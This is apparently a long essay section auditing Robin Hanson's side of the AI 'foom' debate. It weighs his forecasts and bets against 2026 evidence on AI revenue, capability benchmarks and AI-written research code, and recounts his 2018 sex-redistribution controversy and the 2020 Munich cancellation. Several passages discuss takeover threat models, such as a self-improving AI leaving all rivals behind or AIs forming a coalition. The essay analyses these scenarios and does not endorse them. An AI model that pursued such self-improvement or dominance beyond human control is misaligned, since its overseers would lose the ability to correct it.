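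Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, looked for what best predicted 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Pay, the number of workers, and two expert ratings of how vulnerable each job was to automation explained only about 15% of the variation in those reports. A set of 25 job features from O*NET, a government database of occupations, explained about 55%.

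Scholl and Hanson found that the job features that best predicted automation fitted traditional kinds of automation and stayed the same for twenty years. If a new kind had been taking over, those features should have changed, because machines that can read X-rays or draft letters threaten different jobs from machines that bolt doors onto cars. Jobs had changed in ways that made them easier to automate. Hanson, in *No Recent Automation Revolution*, suggests that this happened because machines had already taken over neighbouring tasks. He also complained that the paper he wrote with Scholl had received no media attention, even though it contradicted widely reported claims. *Economics Letters* later published a much shorter version.

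This is good evidence that deep learning had not transformed American work by 2019, seven years after AlexNet, when many people believed it was about to. It supports Hanson's view that impressive demonstrations can come well before economic effects. But the data end before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether language models have changed the pattern since.

Scholl and Hanson found that increases in automation had not predicted changes in pay or employment, and they concluded that "workers have little to fear if such a revolution does come". In this respect the paper goes further than its data allow, because by their own account there was no revolution in automation during the twenty years they studied. Workers' ability to adjust when machines take over a few tasks each year tells us little about what would happen if machines took over most tasks within ten years.

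### The bets

Hanson has long argued that people who make forecasts should bet on them. In 2014, Elon Musk warned that something seriously dangerous could happen within five to ten years. Hanson then looked for statistics that a wave of automation would have to change (*AI Boom Bet Offers*, 2014).

Hanson offered 20-to-1 odds that computers and electronics would not rise above 5% of the American economy by 2025. Their share was 1.56% in 2012 and had been falling since the 1990s. At those odds, anyone who thought the chance of the share passing 5% was better than about 5% should have accepted. No one did at first, but then one person on Twitter took the bet for $50. Another took Hanson's side and offered even longer odds.

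Hanson also bet $1,200 against $100 from Chris Hallquist that workers' share of American income, then 58%, would not fall below 40% by 2025. On 1 January 2025 he announced that he had won but could not find Hallquist.

These bets were a fair answer to people who expected mass unemployment within ten years. They are weak evidence about AI itself, because Hanson chose thresholds that were very hard to reach, such as a tripling of the hardware share. He won the bet on wages even though the period included the release of ChatGPT and the start of the largest investment boom in the history of computing. He correctly predicted how slowly national statistics would move, but someone who expected rapid progress in AI could have taken his side of the bet without contradiction.

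Hanson did worse at predicting the technology. In *This AI boom will also bust*, he compared two imaginary improvements to pipes. One that makes all pipes cheaper could be worth a huge amount, because most of the value of pipes may lie in many small uses. One that works only for the very largest pipes would miss those uses. He thought the methods behind the boom were more like the second. Language models have turned out to be more like the first, since people use them for millions of small jobs, from letters to spreadsheet formulas.

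By August 2020 Hanson had bet that OpenAI's GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Metaculus's question on the bet, *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language* (2020), resolved as "No", so he lost. *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (Lee, 2025) reports that OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025, the first year after the deadline. The bet is the better test of the two, because people could reasonably disagree about the $1 billion threshold when GPT-3 was new.

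In August 2026, five other people agreed a bet on the question at the centre of Hanson's growth theory. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person win if it does not. MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000, so the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

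An economy that grows by 15% a year doubles in about five years, slightly slower than the four-year doubling that Christiano expected before any faster one. Hanson's next growth mode would easily exceed 15% if it arrived in time. He therefore agrees with the optimists about how fast the economy could grow, but his dates put him with Moll. Both sides agree that growth has not reached this rate yet.

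### Speed in 2026

Hanson told Shapira that he would worry more if machines took over jobs much faster and AI revenue also rose. Revenue has risen. Lee puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined expected revenue for 2025 at about $18 billion, or around 0.06% of the American economy. He reports that they were aiming for a combined $45 billion in 2026.

They passed that rate early. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had exceeded $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion the same month. The two add up to about a third of 1% of the American economy, or roughly a tenth of 1% of the world's. Their combined rate is almost four times what it was in late 2025, and growing by the same factor twice more would bring it above 5% of the American economy.

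Hanson can reasonably answer that a third of 1% is still tiny. But a company's sales rarely grow this quickly from such a large base. By any ordinary reading, the revenue part of his warning sign has appeared, but the evidence on jobs is much less clear.

Tests of the systems themselves show faster progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put that length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. The length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a rate that would multiply it by seventeen in a year. In May METR put an early version of a newer Anthropic model at sixteen hours or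 more, and warned that its tasks were now too short to measure such models reliably.

A model that succeeds half the time on a test is still some way from replacing an employee, so these figures overstate how much work companies can delegate to AI. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a century of work remains. They also show AI progressing publicly over years, as Christiano expected, a period that the original foom scenario leaves out.

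### Who is ahead

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5 led it with 150 points in August 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 154, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had regained it by September 2026 with 167. The top score has risen by about 15 points a year, whichever company held the lead. So far no company has used its lead to pull away from the others.

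Companies that publish their models for anyone to download are behind but still competing. On a separate index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points in late September 2026. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of about 46 for its best open model.

This is close to what Hanson predicted in 2022, when he described many suppliers with systems of similar ability. It is the strongest evidence for his side in the record, but a public index covers only the models that companies are willing to have tested, so it would not show any decisive lead inside a laboratory. Yudkowsky also expected the decisive gap to open late, after AI took over its own improvement, so a close race before then does not contradict him.

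Two of Yudkowsky's 2008 predictions about the route to powerful AI can also be checked now. Programmers have brought AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability on many kinds of mental work, a result he had said would count against him to some degree. But he was largely right that the economy of specialised AIs Hanson imagined would not emerge. The same few general models write code, translate contracts and answer medical questions.

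### Whether AI research now drives itself

In *Foom Update*, Hanson took the fact that the AI systems of 2022 did almost no self-improvement as evidence against a foom. This is no longer true of AI systems. Anthropic (2026) says in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September the company added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

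Anthropic reports these figures about itself, and it used its own models to rate who was leading the work. The share of code written by AI can also make the speedup in research look larger than it is. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of a project's time and AI does 80% of the coding instantly. The project then takes 68% as long as before, so it goes about one and a half times as fast, not five times. Running experiments and deciding what to try next still take as long as they did, which is the limit Häggström described in his review of the debate.

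Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) find that the feedback loop cannot yet sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, *k* is still below one. AI makes its developers faster, but the improvements it contributes would dwindle if companies stopped adding people, money and new chips.

Hanson was therefore right in 2022 that the process behind a foom had not started, but events since then favour Yudkowsky's view that it could start. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, even if the ratings are generous. However, several companies are automating their research at the same time, and if the loop sustained itself in all of them, the result would look more like Hanson's shared acceleration than like one machine in a basement.

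| Claim | Who made it | State in 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious AI projects will want Cyc's knowledge | Hanson, 2008 | Wrong | High |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Very probably right | High |
| AI designs will converge and improvements will spread | Hanson, 2008 | Right about methods, less so about what a model has learned | Fairly high |
| A human-level mind could run on an old desktop computer | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Nobody has come close, though it may be possible in principle | High that it misled people about the route |
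| Workers' share of US income will stay above 40% until 2025 | Hanson, 2014 | Right | Settled |
| Human-level AI is at least a century away | Hanson, 2012 and 2019 | Still open, but the trend behind it has broken | Fairly high that it is too long |
| Automation shows no sign of a revolution | Scholl and Hanson, 2019 | Right up to 2019 | High for that period, low for the years since |
| GPT models will earn under $1 billion before 2025 | Hanson, 2020 | Wrong | Settled |
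| Many suppliers will have AI of similar ability | Hanson, 2022 | Right about the models that companies have released | Fairly high for now, low for later stages |
| The economy will speed up for years before any AI dominates | Hanson and Christiano | Neither event has happened | Low |
| AI that improves itself will leave all rivals behind | Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI does more of the research, but the loop does not sustain itself and the lead changes hands | Low |

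## Hanson's reputation as a provocateur and its effect on his AI arguments

Many people know Hanson mainly for views unrelated to AI, some of which have angered readers. People who come across his case against foom may already have an opinion of him.

### Seven weird things

Much of Hanson's other work is about hidden motives. He thinks people often act for reasons they would not admit even to themselves, a theme he and Kevin Simler developed in their book *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). His colleague Tyler Cowen opened the Conversations with Tyler episode *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018) with examples such as Hanson's claims that medicine is not about health and that politics has little to do with policy. The careers advice group 80,000 Hours recommended his essay *Cut Medicine in Half* alongside its own interview with him, *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018).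 Rob Wiblin, who hosted that interview, said Hanson's views were distinctive enough to be called "Hansonian".

He also has a conventional academic record, and George Mason University credits him with more than ninety publications. *Is This Economist Too Far Ahead of His Time?* (Wescott, 2016), a profile for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, quotes Bostrom calling him "perhaps the most original thinker out there in the social sciences today". It also mentions that Hanson pays a monthly fee to have his head frozen when he dies, and that he once argued people should forget 9/11. In a 2010 post he asked why society punishes what he called "gentle silent rape" more severely than cuckoldry. He later added a warning to the post but kept the phrase.

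Over lunch with other George Mason economists, Hanson wondered why academics did not take up more of his ideas. Bryan Caplan told him they would accept one weird thing if everything else were normal, but that he had "seven or more". Hanson answered that he was rolling more dice, so one of them was more likely to come out right.

This answer may justify pursuing many ideas over a career, but it gives readers no extra reason to believe any particular one. In a hypothetical case where seven unrelated ideas each have a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is about 52%, but each idea still has only a 10% chance.

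### The 2018 dispute over sex and income

In April 2018 a man drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto, killing at least ten. A post on his Facebook page had hailed an "Incel Rebellion". "Incel" is short for "involuntarily celibate", and men who call themselves incels online often express hatred of women.

Within days, Hanson published the Overcoming Bias post *Two Types of Envy*, which asked why people who worry about unequal incomes rarely worry about unequal access to sex. He wrote that people with little access to sex might suffer about as much as people with low incomes, and that they might also organise to demand redistribution and "at least implicitly threaten violence". He added in brackets that sex "could be directly redistributed", or that cash could compensate for the lack of it.

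Many people on Twitter accused Hanson of wanting to enslave and rape women. The next day he added that he meant both sexes and that he did not much favor redistribution of any kind except as insurance. He also said there were many other ways to make access to sex less unequal, including cash payments, legal prostitution and encouraging monogamy.

The press coverage was harsh. On 29 April *Slate* published an article by Jordan Weissmann called "Is Robin Hanson America's Creepiest Economist?" Weissmann accused Hanson of a "cheap provocateur's trick", raising explosive questions without taking a position. He also objected to the comparison of rape with cuckoldry, because people fear rape as a violation of their own bodies, which is far worse than hurt pride. In the *New Yorker*, Jia Tolentino called the post a "flippantly dehumanizing thought experiment" and wrote that nobody can redistribute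 women's bodies as if they were a natural resource. Alexandra Scaggs argued in the *Financial Times* that comparing sex with wealth was a category error, since people can transfer wealth but sex is an agreement between two people. Hanson's *Responses to Sex Inequality Critics* quotes Weissmann's article and eight others and answers each.

Holbo (2018), in *Own Troll*, thought the post was an attempt to provoke people who favour redistribution, and that it relied on a bad argument. He wrote that it is easy to explain why someone might favour redistributing goods but not rape.

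Hanson defended himself at length two months later in *Comparing Income & Sex Redistribution*. He used "redistribute" for any policy that changes who has how much of something. Most income comes from jobs, which, like sex, require two parties to agree, and governments redistribute income while leaving workers and employers free to refuse each other. He wrote that policies on sex could leave everyone just as free to refuse. Societies had already influenced who had sex with whom, for example by limiting how many wives a man could have. He had not endorsed any policy, and thought academics should be able to study one without taking sides.

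He also complained that most critics had attacked incels instead of his argument. When some said that poverty kills and celibacy does not, he replied that preventing deaths explains only a tiny part of the redistribution in rich countries. A friend writing on Econlib (2018) agreed with him on this point. The title of a later *Slate* interview called him "the Sex Redistribution Professor", and another Econlib post defended him by pointing out that he does not advocate sex redistribution. The Week's *Our perilous sexual moment* called it regrettable that people so often attack provocative opinions.

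Hanson's point about vetoes is a good answer to the charge that he wanted to force anyone to have sex. But the original post did not mention vetoes, and it quoted a news article about incels who wanted a "state-distributed girlfriend programme", so readers had some excuse for misunderstanding him. One reader of his June post offered a better objection than most of the press did. The reader argued that food tastes the same whether someone earns it or gets it from the state, but a relationship is worth much less if the other person did not choose it. This objection still allows for helping people to meet, which the reader supported. The reader also thought that anyone who breaks a taboo should first understand why it exists.

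### The Munich invitation

Two years later, Hanson lost a speaking invitation over the dispute. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on AI risk. In July 2020 its Munich group invited Hanson to speak about reforming tort law, the law under which people sue for harm, at a meeting in August. EA Munich (2020) said in a public statement that it expected 25 to 30 people. On 4 August, after the group had advertised the talk to other institutions, someone pointed the organisers to some of his writing and the criticism of it.

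They asked the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports such groups, for advice, and it said either decision could be reasonable. The eight volunteers then voted six to one to cancel, with one neutral.

They gave several reasons, not all of which they agreed on. They did not want people to connect Hanson's controversial statements with effective altruism, especially because their group often introduced newcomers to the movement. They were also not confident that they could moderate a heated discussion. Some objected to the statements themselves, fearing that a prominent person could rekindle misogyny even by discussing hypothetical cases, and undo some of the progress women had made. They also mentioned a dispute over one of his tweets about Juneteenth, the American holiday marking the end of slavery.

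The group said the main argument for going ahead was that cancelling would strengthen "cancel culture" and leave room only for uncontroversial ideas. The organisers still thought Hanson had raised "interesting and valuable ideas", and they linked to a recording of his earlier talk on tort law. They admitted they should have checked their speakers sooner and told Hanson earlier what was happening.

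*Some thoughts on the EA Munich // Robin Hanson incident*, a personal post by an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was sympathetic to both sides. The employee thought *Slate* had been uncharitable to Hanson, and that his defenders had been just as uncharitable to the Munich group. The employee found it reasonable for a small group not to host a speaker most of its members don't want to hear, but thought groups should generally choose speakers for their best ideas, not their most controversial ones. A commenter worried that people in the movement were becoming afraid to discuss important subjects, and reported private messages from others who felt the same.

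The employee's second point counts against the decision, because the planned talk was unrelated to the statements that caused the trouble. But a volunteer group has little to gain from a public fight, and anyone who wanted to hear the argument could watch the recording.

### How a reputation could spill over to AI

Controversies like these could affect how people respond to Hanson's unrelated arguments about AI. Organisations might avoid him so as not to be associated with his other views. Readers might give his disagreement less weight because he disagrees with so much. Or the controversies might make people curious about him, so that they pay more attention to what he says about AI.

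The Munich group's cancellation of Hanson's talk is a clear example of an organisation avoiding him. One of the organisers later recalled that a possible partner had refused to work with the group if it hosted him. That would have given the group a reason to cancel even if it had no objection to the talk itself. The talk was about tort law, which Hanson later used as the basis for his proposal for foom liability.

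Other organisations connected with AI risk did work with Hanson. Wescott reports that Hanson had a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy to study AI scenarios, six years after the post about rape and cuckoldry. AI Impacts interviewed him at length in 2019, a year after the sex redistribution dispute. His reputation did not keep him out of the field, though he may have missed some invitations because of it.

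### Discounting a critic who always objects

Even someone who does not mind being associated with Hanson might discount his views on AI because he rejects the consensus on so many subjects. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 questions each have a consensus answer and 20 of those answers are wrong. A selective critic objects to 90% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. A habitual critic objects to 95% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones.

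| | Selective critic | Habitual critic |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 20 wrong answers | 18 | 19 |
| Objections to the 80 right answers | 24 | 64 |
| Total objections | 42 | 83 |
| Chance that the consensus is wrong, given an objection | 43% | 23% |

Before anyone objects, the chance that the consensus is wrong is 20%. An objection from the selective critic raises it to about 43%, but one from the habitual critic raises it only to about 23%. The habitual critic catches slightly more of the consensus's mistakes, but he objects so often when the consensus is right that his objections carry little information.

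This discount applies only to the bare fact that he objects. Suppose he also gives a reason, and a reader who checks it decides that it would be four times as likely to hold up if the consensus were wrong as if it were right. That multiplies the odds that the consensus is wrong by four, whoever gave the reason, and brings the probability to 54% for the habitual critic and 75% for the selective one. A reader who ignored the objection and judged only the reason would get 50%, so with a habitual critic the reader's conclusion depends almost entirely on the reason.

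Readers can check most of Hanson's reasons. His growth figures, his account of how innovations spread and his calculations about waiting are no less accurate because he has odd views on medicine. The estimates he collected informally from AI researchers are harder to check, since he chose whom to ask. His reputation could still do him a lot of damage if busy readers use it to decide whose reasons to read at all.

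Nobody has measured how often Hanson objects when the consensus is right, and it isn't obvious which consensus he rejects on AI. He disagreed with many of the rationalists about foom, but he argued that most AI researchers and growth economists would side with him, which would make Yudkowsky the dissenter among those specialists. Hanson's forecast that the economy could one day double within weeks is much further from what most economists believe, so any discount for contrarianism would apply more to that forecast than to his doubts about foom.

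### Curiosity

A strange claim can also make people pay attention. In a remark quoted on Overcoming Bias, Caplan says he usually thinks "Eh, maybe" about other economists' latest research and forgets it. When Hanson tells him about his latest research, Caplan thinks it is impossible, then thinks about it "for years."

In *The Zeroth Commandment*, Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes a similar experience with Hanson and Cowen's argument that honest people should not agree to disagree. He felt sure it was wrong but struggled to explain why. His first guess was that Hanson and Cowen had forgotten how little time people have to think and talk. He jokes that social media would have taught him to stop there and denounce them as narrow-minded economists.

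The 2018 dispute also brought Hanson's post to a much larger audience. Within a week, the columnist Ross Douthat took up the idea in the *New York Times*. In the passage quoted in Paste's *Ross Douthat & The Incels*, Douthat suggested that "extremists and radicals and weirdos" sometimes see the world more clearly than respectable people do. A reputation for weirdness can therefore count in a writer's favor with some readers.

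Hanson had an audience on AI after both controversies. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list of his appearances on his university website, includes eight conversations about AI between 30 April and 15 May 2023, among them ones with Aaronson, Katja Grace, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The list doesn't show whether his reputation attracted this interest, because ChatGPT had just made AI risk a popular subject and Yudkowsky's warnings had created a demand for someone to answer them.

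### Whether anyone used his other views against him on AI

There is very little direct evidence that anyone has dismissed Hanson's views on AI by citing his views on other subjects. In the closest example, a commenter in a discussion of *Avoiding Munich's Mistakes*, a post that criticised the cancellation, denied that Hanson was an "intellectual ally" of effective altruism. The commenter said Hanson had argued that altruism is all signalling with selfish motives, that people should save money and give it away later, and that the simulation theory gives us less reason to help poor people far away. The commenter did not mention AI, although Hanson's advice to save now and give later is close to his case for waiting on AI risk.

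Caplan, a friend of Hanson's, made his remark about seven weird things to explain why academics in general neglected Hanson's work. The employee who wrote about Munich thought some of Hanson's writing had probably reduced the influence of his best ideas, but didn't say whether those included his ideas about AI. The employee also acknowledged that the controversies might have led more people to his good ideas.

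Hanson's best-known opponents on AI have disputed his arguments rather than his provocations. Yudkowsky attacked his use of past growth, Kokotajlo his trust in competition between AIs, and Carlsmith his claim that fear of AI is prejudice. Some of the neglect of his arguments also predates the controversies of 2018 and 2020. Reviewers of *Superintelligence* mostly overlooked his main objection in 2014, and Christiano left him out of an essay on takeoff published two months before Hanson's post about sex and income.

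People who avoid a speaker because of his reputation seldom announce it, so private decisions may have hurt Hanson more than the public record shows. The Munich group was unusual in publishing its vote and its reasons.

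## Whether Hanson was engaged, tolerated or set aside

In June 2022 Hanson complained in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that it seemed "years since others in this convo engaged me on it". He wrote that he had been part of the conversation about AI risk when it was just starting, as a relative sceptic, and that it had since become much larger. He accepted that he might be missing something the others all understood, since most people who write about AI risk disagree with him, and he admitted that he had read only a small fraction of the newer work. He asked readers to tell him what he was missing.

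Hanson also questioned whether the people who write about AI risk represent everyone who has considered it. He thought his views might be closer to those of people who had considered working on AI risk and found something better to do, and he remarked that advocates get far more resources than sceptics. Suppose 100 economists look into AI risk. Ninety decide it can wait and go back to their old work, while ten find it urgent and take jobs writing about it. A newcomer to the literature will then find ten experts who think the problem is urgent and almost none who disagree. This happens in any field that people join because they think it matters, and it is a good reason not to settle the question by counting experts. It doesn't show that the ninety were right.

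Hanson had been blunter in 2019, when AI Impacts asked him whom else to interview. He said he got very little engagement, and that Yudkowsky and others had stopped answering critics once they had funding and recognition. He conceded that this made some sense for them, but thought they still rushed to answer famous people. He said that when a prominent person made a quip at a conference, they would send messages and recruit others to explain the complications to that person, while long-standing critics who had thought about the subject more carefully got less attention.

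Three readings of this history are possible, and each would leave different evidence:

- *Engaged*: people answer Hanson's premises, such as his claim that innovations are mostly small, and some of them change a text or a plan as a result.
- *Tolerated*: people praise him, invite him and perhaps fund him, but go on assuming whatever they assumed before.
- *Set aside*: people ignore him or refuse to argue.

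A critic who gets a careful rebuttal but changes nobody's plans falls between "engaged" and "tolerated", though closer to "engaged", because someone can get a full hearing and still be wrong.

### 2008 to 2014

A few people clearly engaged with Hanson in these years. The contents list of the e-book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues indicates how closely they followed each other's arguments. Hanson's *Abstraction, Not Analogy* comes just before Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?*, and Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* just before Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. Yudkowsky also showed Hanson a draft of his 2013 report and accepted part of Hanson's response. Bostrom took his figures on past growth from Hanson, so Hanson's opponents were using his work as well as disputing it.

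Hanson's claim that Yudkowsky's side stopped engaging critics once it had money doesn't fit this period well. MIRI was already an established organisation when it asked for a summary of the debate in 2012, and it published the debate as a book a year later. It would have had little reason to do either if it wanted people to forget Hanson.

Outside this small group, Hanson's main point got much less attention. When Caplan announced the e-book on Econlib (2013), he briefly agreed with Hanson about takeoff, then spent most of his post explaining why he doubted that superintelligence would come at all. He argued that very clever people don't seem to get cleverer, even when they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

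The post drew 22 comments, almost all about Caplan's doubts. Several readers answered that a program could change its own code, while a clever person cannot rewire his brain. Others thought people already make themselves more intelligent with pencils, computers and better study habits. Hardly anyone discussed whether one project could keep the gains to itself, the question Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about for two months. Hanson's position was easy to overlook in such a discussion, since he agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would transform the world and with Caplan that no single machine would take it over.

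### 2015 to 2022

The most serious engagement of the next period came from Open Philanthropy, a funder that was deciding how much to worry about advanced AI. In April 2016 its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, and a colleague, Alexander Berger, asked Hanson why he doubted a sudden takeoff. The foundation published notes of the meeting as *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016).

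Karnofsky and Berger started from AI researchers' suggestion to the foundation that a few more advances, each about as important as deep learning, might solve most of the problems between AI and human intelligence. As Hanson broke this down, the brain would have to rely on a fairly small number of algorithms or large design features. One new insight could then greatly improve AI and make the next insight easier to find, and a few such insights would be enough.

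He rejected the premise about the brain because he thought the brain consists of many modules with different structures, and that a single mental task may use many of them. If a task passes through twenty modules that each take the same time, making one of them instantaneous saves only 5% of the total time. He compared this to Google, whose software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy.

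Open Philanthropy thought a different version of the argument was more plausible. A few insights might not directly make an AI better at many things, but they might let it learn very quickly how to improve at them. The finished system could still be as complicated as Hanson expected, since a small set of learning methods would have produced that complexity.

This excellent objection anticipated the strongest criticism that readers later made of Hanson's record, that simple training methods had produced large networks with thousands of skills. The notes contain no direct answer from him, but he did say that a large community of AIs might advance faster through something like cultural evolution, though he pointed out that computers had long been able to share knowledge easily.

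Hanson also suggested that he and his hosts had different intuitions because people trained in economics, unlike those trained in computing, get used to models that allow explosive growth which then doesn't happen.

### What the money shows

Two months after the meeting, Open Philanthropy gave George Mason University a three-year grant for Hanson to work out the social consequences of a multipolar future in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of ordinary software. The foundation hoped he would write a book. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) lists the final total as $277,435, including $12,910 the foundation added in 2017 when the university raised its charge for releasing Hanson from teaching.

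Open Philanthropy found *The Age of Em* thoughtful, although it disagreed with some of the book, and it liked that Hanson already had an outline. It was fairly confident that nobody else would fund the work and that he would turn to other research without the money. It didn't necessarily consider his scenario the most likely one. Its main worry was that it might later decide it could have foreseen that the scenario was very unlikely, because advanced AI had turned out to be quite unlike other software.

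In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson wrote that nobody had ever supported his work on the future before, including the years he had spent on *The Age of Em*. If readers thought the software that eventually does almost every job would differ from the software of the past seventy years, he challenged them to describe the difference in terms familiar to economists or software engineers. He promised to try to stretch his framework to cover the most common answers.

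One commenter made the good argument that software today is a kind of capital, like a printing press or a wind tunnel, while a full AI would be a kind of labour. Hanson's theory would therefore need to explain how software moves from one category to the other. Another commenter thought deep learning was not fundamentally different from existing practice. Hanson invited people to argue with him, but he also wanted them to use his vocabulary. That is reasonable for an economist, though it makes arguing harder for anyone whose objection is about how neural networks learn.

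The sums partly support Hanson's later complaint about resources. In the same year, the foundation gave MIRI $500,000 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support*, 2016). The year before, it had given $1,186,000 to help the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks, pay for more research on AI (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Life Institute — General Support*). Hanson received about $92,000 a year.

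But MIRI is an institute with a staff, while Hanson is one professor. Open Philanthropy also had doubts about both. Its technical advisers thought MIRI's main line of research had limited potential compared with other approaches and was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. It is hard to say the foundation set Hanson aside when it funded both sides of the 2008 debate in the same year, while expecting that either might be working on the wrong problem.

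Whether the grant counts as engagement depends on what it changed. Hanson would otherwise have worked on something else, but there is no sign that the grant changed Open Philanthropy's assumptions about AI. The foundation described it mainly as a way to get more scenarios analysed. When AI Impacts interviewed Hanson in September 2019, a few months after the three-year grant ended, he said he had spent the last few years on data about the automation of American jobs. That work was useful but narrower than the book he had proposed.

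Affiliations are weaker evidence than grants. Voices in AI's *Episode 60*, a podcast interview about ems, introduces Hanson as a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute. He held that position under Bostrom for more than seventeen years, including the whole period in which he says nobody engaged him. The position shows that Bostrom's institute was happy to be associated with him, but not that anyone there was still answering his arguments, so it fits "tolerated" better than "engaged" or "set aside".

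### Why it was hard to argue

Hanson's interview with AI Impacts was long and friendly, and he offered to do a second round. But he complained during it that the interviewers were "shy" about stating their own arguments. If they had made a positive case, he and they could have debated it. Instead they mostly asked for his opinions, so he had to guess which arguments he was supposed to answer.

Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, said that many safety researchers' economic arguments existed only vaguely in their heads, and that they did not claim to have detailed models written down. Some people also thought that anyone with a model predicting AI very soon should perhaps not publish it. If she was right, part of the silence Hanson noticed had nothing to do with him, because researchers had not written their reasons down for anyone.

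Hanson suggested asking her other interviewees how many of the people who share their concern about AI share it for the same reason. He had recently run a Twitter poll that offered four reasons why democracy is good, and the votes split fairly evenly among them. If people agree that AI is dangerous but each has a different reason, outsiders have no common argument to check. Later sceptics made a similar complaint, including Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

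He also thought that anyone with a good economic argument about AI should show it to economists for criticism. This is fair, but by the same standard Hanson's claims about how minds are built needed checking by people who build neural networks.

### The response to his complaint

Two people shared *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* within days of each other on LessWrong, a site Hanson had indirectly helped to create. The first thought Hanson was wrong but wanted to see how others would respond. The second posted *Robin Hanson asks "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?"* after searching the site for Hanson's name and missing the earlier post, which was not on the first pages of results. The second person wrote in the introduction that Hanson had been quiet for a while since the foom debate, but he had published another post on foom the month before. This second LessWrong post received 22 points, a modest score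 for the site.

Kokotajlo and Hanson each thought the other side had stopped listening. In the discussion under the earlier post, *Linkpost* (2022), Kokotajlo wrote that Hanson was giving his own argument for safety without engaging with the arguments for risk, and added, "I therefore don't feel particularly motivated to engage with him." He still went on to debate Hanson at length about whether AIs would form a coalition, though at one point he said he doubted that Hanson had the time or interest for a long discussion.

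Other readers also responded to the substance. One was baffled that Hanson, who had written so clearly about how badly companies serve the people they are meant to serve, found it reassuring to compare AI to a company. Another called the case for waiting "pretty good", noting that Karnofsky saw a one-in-three chance that transformative AI would not arrive this century. In that case, this reader thought, other causes such as preventing pandemics might deserve the money more. A third replied that a two-in-three chance still made AI the most important thing going on, and that Hanson would have to show that AI had less than a 10% chance of arriving within the reader's lifetime.

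When Hanson asked what he was missing, people told him within days, but in the comments under someone else's link to his post. He was mostly absent from the longer essays that shaped thinking about takeoff in these years, even from those that reached conclusions like his. "Tolerated" describes the period best, because people gave him money, a title, a long interview and a few good replies, though those essays alone would fit "set aside".

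### 2023 to 2026

After ChatGPT's release, a much larger audience wanted to hear from Hanson, and podcast hosts gave him more time than ever to explain himself. Some writers also examined his arguments closely. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reader with "huge respect" for his rationality replied to his March 2023 post passage by passage and remained as worried as before. Carlsmith's 2024 essay comes closest to the full definition of engagement, because he rejected most of Hanson's argument about prejudice but still urged people working on alignment to take part of it seriously.

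LessWrong's annual review gives a rough idea of what the site's regular members thought of the old debate. According to *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, members nominate posts that seem important, write reviews of them, and then vote. The final vote is quadratic, so giving a post twice as much support takes four times as many points, which discourages voters from putting all their points into one post.

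The debate audit that found slightly in Hanson's favour came 98th in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, where it is numbered 97 because the list starts at zero. Members wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them. LessWrong displays only the top 50 in its collection of the year's best writing, so the audit missed the collection, but it finished in the top 2% of all posts from that year.

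The site also weighted each person's votes in proportion to the standing they had earned there. Most long-term users' votes counted for about eight or nine times the basic weight, and a few users' votes counted for up to fourteen times. The 408 voters included many of the people most likely to remember the debate, and the weighting gave those people the most influence on the result.

A post about Davidson's model of takeoff speeds came twelfth on the list, so voters cared a great deal about how quickly AI might transform the economy. Yudkowsky's essay calling for a worldwide halt to AI development came sixth. Four titles on the list contain Yudkowsky's name, and only the audit's contains Hanson's. The community was much more interested in the question Hanson had raised than in going back to what he had said about it.

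*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that people remember a "mythology" of the debate that differs from the positions the two men took, which is one reason why going back to it would have been worthwhile. In the annual review, one member thought it very valuable to revisit an old debate once evidence had come in, especially when one side was claiming victory, but also thought that the audit had misread the evidence in several places.

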